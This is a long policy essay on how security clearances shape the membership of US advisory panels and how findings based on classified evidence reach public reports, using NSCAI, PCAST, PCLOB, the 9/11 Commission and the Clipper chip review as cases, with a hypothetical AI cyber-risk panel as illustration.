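Nobody seems to have counted the experts who turn down a panel because they would have to submit later work for review. The closest evidence is a survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which reported in 2020 that most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. But people who are comfortable with defence funding may still object to having their later work reviewed.

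The objection is likely to be strongest in universities, where careers depend on publishing quickly and some institutions, including Stanford, restrict secret research. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that about 74% of the top AI researchers in the United States had held university posts while publishing their work over the previous decade. The data end in September 2022, and companies have hired many academics since.

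Classified evidence takes more of a member's time than public evidence, because it has to be read in an approved room, often in Washington, rather than on a train. A chief executive can ask her staff to summarise a public report, but she usually has to read a classified one herself. The work may also be unpaid. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* provides for outside members' travel expenses but not for a salary. A large company can easily lend an employee on those terms, while a small charity may struggle to.

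### The people who are easiest to clear

People with prior ties to government have an advantage at almost every stage. A former official may still have an active clearance, and a contractor's employee may hold one for her job. They also know how to fill in the forms and have less to fear from the publication rules, which already bind them.

Members from industry often work for companies that want something from the government. While NSCAI was meeting in 2019, Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Oracle was suing over its exclusion. People from all three companies sat on the commission. In its final report, the commission urged the government to double AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. The increase would have helped universities as well as the technology industry, so a commission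 of professors might have asked for it too. Congress didn't provide the money. Members of Congress (2026) put actual federal spending on AI over five years at $3.3 billion.

The ethics rules deal with part of this problem. An official can let an adviser take part despite a financial conflict by certifying in writing that the need for her services outweighs it, and anyone can ask for a copy of that waiver. But the law addresses financial interests, and some conflicts are hard to measure in money. Suppose an engineer's firm builds software for the NSA, and her panel has to decide whether the NSA set the right threshold for dangerous models. Her advice may not affect the value of her shares, but she might hesitate to tell her firm's best customer that it made a mistake.

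The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve in the testing have a similar problem, because they depend on agencies for their funding. An academic with no contracts is freer to criticise those agencies but will usually take the longest to clear.

### NSCAI and PCAST compared

The table groups NSCAI's 15 commissioners and the first 13 members of the 2026 PCAST by their main affiliation when they were appointed. It leaves out PCAST's two co-chairs. PCAST can have up to 24 members, and the names of the first 13 come from FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*.

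| Main affiliation | NSCAI | PCAST, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5: Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Google's cloud business, and Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google | 10: founders or heads of Meta, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Dell, Coinbase, Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion, and two people from Oracle |
| Investment | 2: In-Q-Tel and Alsop Louie Partners | 2: Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg |
| Universities and research institutes | 5: Georgetown, Dakota State, SRI International, a Florida research institute and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 1: University of California, Santa Barbara |
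| Former senior officials without another main post | 3: two from the Defense Department and one from the Federal Communications Commission | 0 |

Safra Catz of Oracle served on both. At least five of the 13 PCAST members are immigrants (Catz, Friedberg, Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang and Lisa Su), so being born abroad doesn't keep people off such panels.

NSCAI had much closer ties to the security agencies. Robert Work had been deputy defense secretary, and Jason Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research fund. Two other commissioners had led In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA helped to set up. One would expect such ties if clearances had shaped the choice, but also if members of Congress simply wanted people who knew about defence. We can't distinguish the two explanations from the list of names alone.

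The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a better test of whether clearance requirements change who serves, because several presidents have appointed one under similar clearance rules. In Trump's first term, eight of its 15 members were university scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics, which found a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. R&D World counted 20 members of the National Academies among Biden's 30 appointees. The number of academics has since fallen to one in 13, and clearance rules didn't change nearly enough to explain that drop.

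Trump also had time to get a dozen professors cleared. He re-established PCAST in January 2025 and named its first members 14 months later, which is longer than the average Top Secret case takes, even for contractors. He didn't need to clear them anyway, because the council can do much of its work without classified information. Political choice explains who was appointed. SEJ's *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* quotes *Science* as noting that the list included several of Trump's biggest supporters in the technology industry.

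A president might reasonably want advice from people who build chips and run large companies. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, told Scientific American that Su and John Martinis, the only academic, were outstanding in science and technology. One critic complained that there was "not a single biologist" on the first list. This gap became more serious in October, when the Super Intelligence Force asked PCAST for a study that includes biosecurity. The study will also cover risks from models like those Meta and Google build. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told R&D World that the council was full of conflicts of interest.

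Congress can prevent such a narrow choice of members. When it created the National AI Advisory Committee, it required members from universities, companies, federal laboratories and nonprofit groups, including civil rights and disability rights organisations. PCAST only has to meet FACA's general requirement that a committee be "fairly balanced".

### Will a court enforce balance?

Judges disagree about whether they can enforce those words. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a panel of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Anti-hunger campaigners wanted seats because the panel might recommend cuts to food programmes. The court ruled against them, reasoning that executives were suited to the panel's job of applying private-sector cost-control methods.

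Six years later, three judges of the same court disagreed about whether a committee on food safety was balanced. One thought it was, one thought it wasn't, and the third thought the question was not one a court could decide. An appeals court in New Orleans decided in 1999 that it could review a committee's balance, but found no breach. In 2008 the appeals court in San Francisco refused to consider whether a trade committee needed a public health member, because FACA gave it no standard to apply.

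Plaintiffs had more success in 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency had barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees, while people employed by industry could still serve. The federal appeals court in Washington held that courts could review whether the ban left committees unbalanced, and that the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy. Later that year, a district judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing had violated FACA because all its members came from law enforcement. He allowed the commission to publish its report only with a notice of the violation.

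So a challenge is most likely to succeed in Washington, against a panel that leaves out a whole side of the argument. A clearance requirement, like the environmental agency's rule, looks neutral but excludes some kinds of people more than others. But it would be easier to defend, because FACA measures balance against the committee's work, and officials could say that nobody can assess the NSA's classified tests without reading them. The requirement would be harder to defend for a panel that spends most of its time on jobs or education.

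### Victoria Cummock and the classified annex

Balancing a committee's membership achieves little if some members can't see the evidence. The leading case is *Cummock v. Gore* (available on FindLaw), which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in June 1999.

Victoria Cummock's husband died in the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. In August 1996, after another airliner exploded off Long Island, President Clinton appointed her to a commission on aviation safety and security led by Vice President Al Gore. She was the only member to dissent from its final report in February 1997. Three months later she sued, saying the commission had withheld papers she needed to write an informed dissent.

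Secrecy was only part of her complaint. She had seen Gore and the former CIA director John Deutch reading a briefing paper an inch thick, asked for a copy and received four pages. She also asked for the commission's correspondence with an airline trade association and information about breathing equipment for passengers. The staff told her they had nothing on breathing equipment, but she later learned that a company had written to them about it two weeks before she asked. She never got a "classified annex" that she had heard somebody mention and had asked for, although she said she had the necessary clearance and the government didn't dispute this.

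The government argued mainly that FACA gave committee members no more right to information than the general public. It could have made the narrower argument that she had no need to know what was in the annex. Its lawyer suggested in court that officials could appoint someone to a committee and then exclude her from its work. The judges called this position "rather astonishing". They held that a member has a right to take part fully, and that a commission cannot deny a cleared member information the commission had relied on, even if FOIA would let officials withhold it from the public. The court sent the case back for a judge to find out what she still hadn't seen, and said she must be able to revise her dissent if she was entitled to more documents.

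Cummock won more than two years after the commission had reported, but the decision still matters because it weakens agencies' power to withhold information on need-to-know grounds. Judge Judith Rogers wrote separately that a member's right to participate seemed to satisfy the need-to-know test by itself, though she left the lower court free to examine this. On that view, the NSA could not easily show its results to five cleared members of a panel and withhold them from a sixth who had asked awkward questions.

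### When only some members are cleared

Cummock's victory doesn't help a member without a clearance. Rogers wrote that a committee might plausibly claim the right to consider classified information that some of its members could not see, and that the court had not decided whether this would violate their right to participate. But the majority's reasoning partly favors those members. It warned that a committee could be balanced only in name if officials shut out the person appointed to represent a particular view.

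Clearance requirements could tilt a committee toward industry without anyone intending it. A panel of 12 might have five members from companies, five professors and two civil liberties advocates. If all five company members already have clearances but only one professor and one advocate do, company members make up 42% of the panel and 71% of the people who hear the NSA's evidence. When the cleared members report that the threshold is sound, the other five members have to trust a group with an industry majority.

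The panel might still reach the right answer. Officials could reduce the imbalance by sponsoring the professors and advocates for clearances before the panel starts work, though that would delay the panel.

### Removing an adviser by removing a clearance

A government can also change a panel's membership after the panel starts work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission from 1947 to 1952. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the bomb.

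Oppenheimer stayed on as a consultant until the commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-member board held closed hearings the following spring. It considered his past links with communists, which officials had known about for years, and his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's lawyers had to leave the room during some of the secret testimony because, unlike the government's lawyer, they had no clearance. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to end.

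In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, then Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled that decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

The law gives advisers only a little more protection now. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state, because of his criminal convictions and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled by five to three that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. A few months later, in a case against the CIA, the court left room for dismissed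 employees to bring constitutional claims.

The reasoning in *Egan* rests on the President's role as commander in chief. In a later opinion, the Justice Department quoted the Supreme Court on that role and treated the power to control secrets as coming mainly from the Constitution, not from any act of Congress. In the same opinion, it concluded that the classification appeals panel could review decisions by the head of the CIA, so the President's authority over secrets doesn't free every agency from checks within the executive branch.

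### The revocations of 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearances of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and of about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he withdrew access to classified information from another group of opponents, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. They included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI.

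The case closest to an AI panel involves Chris Krebs, who ran the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him for saying that the 2020 election had been secure. In April 2025, Trump revoked his clearance and suspended those of people at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. Krebs resigned from the company within days. A similar order against Miles Taylor, another former official, also covered people associated with him at the University of Pennsylvania. An adviser who works for a contractor or a university therefore has to consider how her criticism might harm her colleagues as well as herself.

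Some of those affected have won in court. Trump had also targeted several law firms, partly by suspending their lawyers' clearances, and four district judges ruled for the firms in May and June 2025. In December another judge blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance. He distinguished the case from *Egan* because officials had not individually assessed whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets, but he allowed them to do so through the normal process. The government appealed, so advisers cannot assume that distinction will hold.

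There is a serious case for giving the government wide discretion over clearances. A clearance decision predicts what someone may do, and judges have no special skill at making such predictions. A wrong approval can also do more harm than a wrong refusal, because it can permanently expose an agent or a method of interception, while a refusal hurts one person. To defend a refusal in court, officials might have to disclose the intelligence behind it. And a president can hardly be expected to keep sharing secrets with an adviser he no longer trusts while a lawsuit runs for years.

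These arguments are strongest when someone has examined the evidence about a particular person. They do much less to justify targeting a list of political opponents, or suspending a whole company's clearances because of one employee. But to distinguish these cases, a court has to ask about motive, and in *Egan* the government persuaded the Supreme Court to keep outsiders from reviewing much the same questions.

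Trump can dismiss members of PCAST, so he wouldn't need control over clearances to remove them. That control matters more for a panel whose members he did not choose, such as another NSCAI or a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. An administration that could not easily replace those members could still stop them from reading the classified evidence, though they would keep their seats and votes.

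## How do findings based on secrets get into a public report?

Members who have read the NSA's test results still can't publish them. An official with authority over the information must release it, or the members must write the report without it. Panels handle this in four main ways, often in the same report: they put the secret material in an annex, write from public sources and check the text against secret ones, persuade officials to declassify particular facts, or let officials black out passages.

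### The classified annex

A classified annex is a supplement to a public report, given only to readers with security clearances. Under its statute, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's reports "shall be made publicly available, but may include a classified annex", as the US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in 2019. The commission could therefore put secrets in an annex but could not issue an entirely secret report.

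It is unclear whether NSCAI ever wrote a secret annex. Its *Final Report* mentions many briefings, some of them classified. The supplements in *Appendices and Blueprints* include a glossary, draft legislation and a table of funding recommendations. No public document seems to describe a secret annex, but the rule on annexes did not require the commission to announce one.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is the closest comparison. Congress made it an independent commission in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). FOIA doesn't apply to that branch, and FACA covers panels that advise the executive, so the commission was probably exempt from the duties that the court imposed on NSCAI. Its statute probably has a similar rule on annexes, since defence acts often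 include one.

In April 2025 the commission published its action plan, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. Its announcement, which the National Law Review quoted, referred to more than 1,800 consultations and a review of both classified and unclassified material. That description does not show which recommendations, if any, depended on secrets. It is also unclear whether Congress received an annex.

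The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) directs people who write documents from classified sources to put secrets in a classified addendum, where practicable, if they make up only a small part of the text. The public can then read most of the report without waiting for declassification, and officials and members of Congress get the details.

Outsiders cannot read a classified annex, so they cannot check whether it supports the public report. A panel may also be tempted to put its harshest criticism in the annex, where few people outside the criticised agency will read it. A panel can avoid some of these problems by publishing all its recommendations and using the annex only for evidence.

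### Writing from public sources

A panel needs much less help from officials if it writes its report from published research, company documents and open testimony. Cleared members then read the secret evidence to check that the draft isn't badly wrong. If a laboratory had published a result of 40 successes in 100 attempts, and the NSA's secret result was close to that, the members could leave the laboratory's figure in the report and the NSA would not have to release anything.

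This method works badly when the secret evidence contradicts the public evidence. If the NSA's testers succeeded 80 times in 100, members who keep the public figure of 40 are publishing a number they think is misleading. If they delete it, anyone who compares the final report with an earlier public draft may guess why. They might warn that public tests often understate what a model can do, but they would need a public reason for saying so, such as the short time the laboratory gave the model.

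A leak doesn't solve the problem either, because under the 2009 order information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure. If a newspaper printed the NSA's score, the cleared members still could not confirm it in their report, even though an uncleared academic could discuss it publicly.

### How officials review a draft

The staff first mark each paragraph and heading with its classification, usually a letter or two in brackets, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. The whole document takes the highest marking of any part, so one Secret paragraph makes a 100-page draft Secret. The paragraph markings show the authors which passages they have to rewrite, move to an annex or ask officials to declassify.

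Most of these markings come from the source documents. The staff also record each fact's source and carry over the date it is due to become public. If a paragraph draws on several sources, it takes the latest date. Replacing the NSA's figure with the laboratory's removes the marking.

Unclassified facts can also become classified in combination. The order allows this if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standard for classification and that none of them reveals separately. For example, the NSA might let the panel say that one model exceeded the agency's threshold, and later that another did not. If laboratories have published scores of 40 for the first model and 35 for the second on the same test, a reviewer who approved each fact could still object to a table of all four, because it would suggest that the threshold is equivalent to a score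 between 35 and 40.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since intelligence services do piece together secrets from scattered facts. But it makes review hard to predict, because authors can't tell from the marking on each fact whether officials will allow the combination.

Each agency reviews the information it classified. A draft that uses material from the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department has to go to all three, and any of them can delay it. The Director of National Intelligence can overrule an intelligence agency on information about intelligence sources, methods or activities, after consulting the agency or its department. This gives Jay Clayton, the director and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, some power over what the NSA keeps secret, though a test of a commercial AI model may not count as an intelligence activity.

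The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A panel has trouble proving that a reviewer had one of these motives, especially when the passage also contains plausibly secret information.

### How long review takes, and who can appeal

The order sets no deadline for reviewing a committee's report. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted on 3 April 2014 to seek the release of a summary of its report on the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, and published the summary eight months later, on 9 December. The dispute over its release was unusually bitter, and reviewing a short report on AI tests might take a few weeks. But the Senate committee could put much more pressure on the CIA than an advisory panel could on the NSA.

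The dispute was largely about redaction, the blacking out of passages. Officials first removed about 15% of the summary, including pseudonyms that readers needed to follow individual officers through the story. After months of negotiation, they reduced this to about 7%. Redaction can make a text unreadable, but it shows readers where something is missing and roughly how much. When a passage is rewritten instead, readers may never know that anything was left out.

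Cleared members can formally challenge a classification marking they think is wrong. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's implementing directive, the agency should respond within 60 days. If it hasn't responded within 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has a long backlog. Members can't use this procedure for documents they submit for prepublication review under their nondisclosure agreements, so the committee should find out at the start which kind of review its draft is getting.

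Uncleared members can request a declassification review, but the order exempts material that originates with committees appointed by the sitting President. If PCAST wrote a classified annex on AI risk, nobody could request its review under this procedure until Trump left office. Uncleared members could still file a FOIA request, but an agency would probably deny it under Exemption 1.

A panel that wants an answer before it publishes is therefore more likely to get one by appealing informally to the head of the agency or the White House. It can also say publicly that the review is holding up its report.

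### The surveillance reports of 2014

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) negotiated the release of a large amount of secret information. It is an independent agency, not an advisory committee, and has five seats. It examines whether counter-terrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties, and its members can read classified files.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked about two surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government was collecting the emails and calls of foreigners abroad and compelling American companies to help. On 12 June a group of senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate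 and write an unclassified report.

The board held a public workshop on 9 July and a hearing on 4 November, took written comments through the government's public website, and received classified briefings. In its report on the telephone records, published on 23 January 2014, the board said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It voted three to two to recommend ending the programme. Its conclusion about the programme's value depended on secret files, but readers could understand it and officials could dispute it without seeing the files.

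The board held another hearing on 19 March, only on Section 702. Witnesses included academics, privacy advocates, and people from industry and human rights groups. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), the board then asked the intelligence agencies to declassify additional facts for the report, and they released many of them. David Medine, who chaired the board, said that over 100 facts were declassified for its first investigations, according to Lawfare.

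The intelligence agencies also reviewed the draft for classified information. The board made some changes for accuracy but said that none of the changes from the review affected its analysis or recommendations. PCLOB's *Sunshine Act Meeting* (2014) scheduled the vote on the report for an open meeting on 2 July 2014, and the board published the report that day.

The report called the Section 702 programme valuable and found no evidence of intentional abuse. But it warned that parts of the programme came close to the limits of the Constitution, partly because the government was collecting an unknown and possibly large number of Americans' communications. Four of the five members added their views in two separate statements, which showed readers where they disagreed.

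Negotiation needed the agencies' cooperation, and the whole process, from the senators' letter to the second report, took more than a year. The agencies had reasons to cooperate that those dealing with an AI panel might not have. Snowden's leaks had already exposed both programmes, and a fuller account might correct mistakes in the press. An agency that has kept its AI tests secret gains less from releasing them, and it may be more willing to declassify its successes than its failures. Still, the 2014 finding on telephone records shows that a determined panel can publish an unwelcome conclusion.

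### The board since 2025

President Trump removed the board's Democratic members in early 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. It had adopted rules for operating without one in October 2024, and its staff used them to publish a new report on Section 702 on 2 April 2026, shortly before the section was due to expire.

PCLOB used methods similar to those of 2014 for its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board must by law publish as much as it can without releasing classified information, and the agencies again declassified some facts at its request. According to the report, the White House, the relevant agencies and Congress also received a classified version with significant additional information. The public version includes precise figures, for example that the FBI's searches for Americans'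 information fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025.

The report is less clear on other subjects. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed it but found its section on checking foreign travellers "somewhat opaque" because of classification rules. In that section, the staff questioned whether the agencies were doing what Congress wanted, so the rules made their criticism harder to follow.

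The main complaint, which civil liberties groups made in Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), was that the report was not the work of an independent board with several members. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed the 2024 rules. The figures may be correct, and readers can check some of them in published government reports. But no board with a quorum voted on the conclusions, and there were no dissents from members who had read the same files.

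Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) reported on 1 July that an appeals court had let the dismissals stand while the case continued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. That probably weakened the pair's case, because the law on PCLOB doesn't expressly protect its members from dismissal. The appeals court had heard their argument by 17 November, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

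### The 9/11 Commission and the President's briefings

The 9/11 Commission had a harder negotiation because it wanted documents that the White House had never intended outsiders to read. Congress created the commission in November 2002 to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its ten members, five from each party, asked for copies of the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence summary that only the President and a few senior officials see.

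In November 2003 the White House agreed to let four people from the 9/11 Commission read President's Daily Briefs, but only two of them could see all the briefs the commission had requested. The four could take notes, but the White House would check these before they shared them with the other members. Two Democratic commissioners objected to the deal. Early in 2004, after the commission had considered a subpoena, the White House let all ten members read a summary.

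One of the briefs became a public controversy that spring. It was dated 6 August 2001, and its title said that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testified on 8 April 2004 that it contained mostly historical information. The White House declassified most of it two days later, revealing that it also mentioned "patterns of suspicious activity in this country consistent with preparations for hijackings".

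The commission published its report on 22 July 2004 and reprinted the brief. For most of the others it gave only a count, saying that more than 40 articles in the daily briefs between 20 January and 10 September 2001 had related to bin Laden. Readers could see from the count how often the subject had reached the President, and it revealed no agent or intercepted message. But they could judge how specific or urgent the warnings were only from the one brief they could read.

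Even the 9/11 Commission could not publish everything on time. Its staff finished a separate paper on aviation security in August 2004, and officials released a redacted version about five months later, after the presidential election. They released a fuller version in September 2005.

### One finding in three versions

The invented committee on AI cyber risk, which met in March 2027, can use the same methods. The table shows three ways to write one of its findings.

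| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Classified | In February 2027 the NSA ran the model 50 times against a copy of a power company's network. The model took control in 31 runs without human help, against a threshold of 20. In 12 of those runs it used a flaw in a common remote-access program that a foreign intelligence service is also exploiting. |
| Public | In government tests in early 2027, the model took control of a simulated power company network without human help in more than half of its attempts. This was enough to put it above the government's threshold for a covered frontier model. |
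| Vague | Advanced AI models present significant and evolving cyber risks, and government and industry should continue to work together to address them. |

The public version leaves out the exact score, the threshold, the flaw and the foreign service. The NSA would still have to declassify the kind of network it used, the fact that the model succeeded more than half the time, and the fact that the model exceeded the threshold. The last fact would probably be the hardest to release, especially if the report also discussed models that fell below the threshold.

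A power company that reads the public version learns that it may face automated attacks. An independent laboratory can run a similar test and report whether it gets a similar result. Someone who doubts the finding can ask how realistic the simulated network was. The flaw belongs in the classified annex, with a recommendation that the NSA warn the program's manufacturer. If the committee wants to publish all its recommendations, it can publicly recommend that the NSA tell manufacturers about flaws it discovers during AI tests.

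The vague version would be just as true if the model had failed all 50 times. It contains no secrets, so reviewers would approve it quickly, and a committee short of time may settle for it after the reviewers reject two better drafts. Members with opposite views of the evidence could all sign it, and the five uncleared members could easily vote for it, though their votes would mean very little.

The committee can strengthen the public version without releasing more about the model. It can say that seven of its 12 members read the NSA's results, how many of the seven agreed with the finding, and whether the review changed any conclusions.

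## What happened when cleared outsiders judged secret evidence for the public?

Readers of that committee's report would have to trust its seven cleared members about what the NSA had found. The US government has asked the public for this kind of trust before. In four cases between 1976 and 2012, outsiders heard secret evidence about encryption, Soviet weapons or the misuse of biology, and advised officials or the public on it. Enough information has since become public to check their judgement, at least in part.

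### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to give the public strong encryption while still letting police wiretap calls. Manufacturers would build telephones with a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, which encrypted calls using Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and classified Secret. Each chip had its own key, and two "escrow agents" would each hold one part of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both parts and decrypt the call.

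Cryptographers are reluctant to trust a cipher they can't examine, because designers often miss weaknesses that others find. President Clinton therefore promised to show the Skipjack cipher to "respected experts from outside the government", who would report their findings publicly. The acting director of NIST sent invitations, and five experts accepted: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif, a computer company.

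They were well qualified, but several of them had ties to the government or the product. Sandia is a government-funded nuclear weapons laboratory. Kent already knew some of the algorithms the NSA used to protect classified data. Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that contained the chip, and the government had agreed to buy a significant number of them at more than $1,000 each, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011).

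The reviewers spent three days in June with NSA staff, including Skipjack's designer, who gave them a complete description of the cipher and the reason for each feature. They worked separately for about four weeks, met again for three days in July, and dated their report 28 July. Denning ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, whose staff helped program them. She also used suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not on the panel.

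Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) admitted in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that they had no time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many years of work. They focused instead on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some tests of their own.

The reviewers first asked how long an attacker would need to try every key. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, so there were 2^80 possible keys, or about a trillion trillion. DES, the existing government standard, had a 56-bit key. Skipjack's extra 24 bits made the search 2^24, or about 17 million, times longer. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. After 24 halvings, which would take 36 years, breaking Skipjack would cost the same as breaking DES did in 1993. They concluded that this kind of attack posed no significant risk for the next 30 to 40 years.

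They also saw no significant risk that someone would find a shortcut. They wrote that officials had to keep the cipher secret for law enforcement and national security reasons, but that its strength didn't depend on the secrecy.

This review covered only the cipher. The reviewers left the escrow system for a final report because the government was still designing parts of it. No final report seems to have appeared.

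### How officials used the review

The government formally proposed the Clipper standard on 30 July, two days after the date on the interim report. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected and forwarded about three quarters of them. Many commenters objected to the secret cipher, and even more, including seven federal organisations, complained that officials had not announced the details of the escrow system.

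In NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the government answered the complaint about missing details partly by pointing out that independent experts had examined the classified algorithm. But those experts hadn't yet given an opinion on the escrow system, which was what the commenters wanted to know about. NIST also said that Skipjack had no trap doors or known weaknesses, while the reviewers had more carefully written only of "no significant risk".

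### Blaze's attack on the escrow system

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had no access to the classified details. After he and a colleague published a factual summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters and gave him sample cards containing a chip closely related to the Clipper chip. He asked whether he could publish what he found, and to his surprise the NSA's staff agreed.

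Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without giving the police access. At the start of each conversation, a chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The field contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the conversation's key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. Police who intercepted the field could use the serial number to get the chip's key from the escrow agents, and then recover the conversation's key. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that passed its checks.

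But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's secret chip key, so it couldn't check whether the police would be able to use the field. By sending altered fields to the chip and seeing which it rejected, Blaze worked out that the chip relied on the checksum. The 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer to find an acceptable field by trial and error. The receiving chip would accept that field even though it was useless to the police.

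Blaze sent the NSA a copy of his paper in 1994. Somebody passed another copy to The New York Times, which put the story at the top of its front page.

The flaw threatened wiretaps rather than users' privacy, so it weakened the five reviewers' case for keeping the cipher secret without contradicting their conclusions about Skipjack's strength. They had argued that anyone who knew the algorithm could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but gave the police no access. NIST had told the public that classification prevented this. Blaze got much the same result with the government's own chip, without knowing the algorithm.

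NIST (1994) replied in June that key escrow still met its basic design objective and was the only technology of its kind. Most people probably would not have bothered to defeat the escrow feature, but the criminals police most wanted to listen to had the strongest reason to do so.

The reviewers might have found the flaw if they had finished the second half of their work. NSA staff had briefed them on the structure of the access field in June 1993, so they had better information than Blaze did. We can't tell whether they missed the problem or never got far enough to look for it.

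### Skipjack after declassification

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, which let anyone test the reviewers' other conclusions. The cipher scrambles each block of data in 32 similar steps, called rounds, and cryptographers usually begin by attacking a version with fewer rounds. After only several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues reported an attack on 16 rounds that was faster than trying every key (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). They suggested that Skipjack might not have "huge margins of safety".

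Further work showed how small Skipjack's security margin was. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) described an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds. It took about as much work as 2^78 encryptions, which was only four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys, and it did not work directly on the full cipher. They had also studied a version with all 32 rounds but without three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining two numbers), and could break it in a few seconds on a personal computer.

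So the reviewers seem to have been right that no practical shortcut could break the full Skipjack cipher. This may show how precisely the NSA could judge what was strong enough. But few people who read "no significant risk" in 1993 would have guessed that an attack would work against 31 of its 32 rounds. The reviewers had tested Skipjack against differential cryptanalysis, which studies how differences between two inputs affect the outputs. The 31-round attack used a new variant of that method, which a five-week review could hardly have anticipated.

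Their forecast of 30 to 40 years was too optimistic as a guide for users. In a presentation on changes to government encryption standards, Roginsky judged 80-bit security insufficient and gave Skipjack encryption only legacy status from the end of 2010, 17 years after the review. Governments try to retire a key length well before anyone can search all the keys, so this doesn't mean that anyone had done so. When NIST later proposed to stop certifying Skipjack altogether, Schneier (2016) saw nothing sinister and thought the cipher was just out of date, as he wrote in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*.

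Clipper had failed long before then, for reasons unrelated to whether Skipjack was a good cipher. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on Clipper, and Blaze believes key escrow would have failed even without his paper. The database of keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and the plan required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

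### The cryptography study of 1996

Congress wanted a broader review than the five cryptographers could give. In late 1993 it asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to study national encryption policy. The Council appointed a committee of 16 under Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state.

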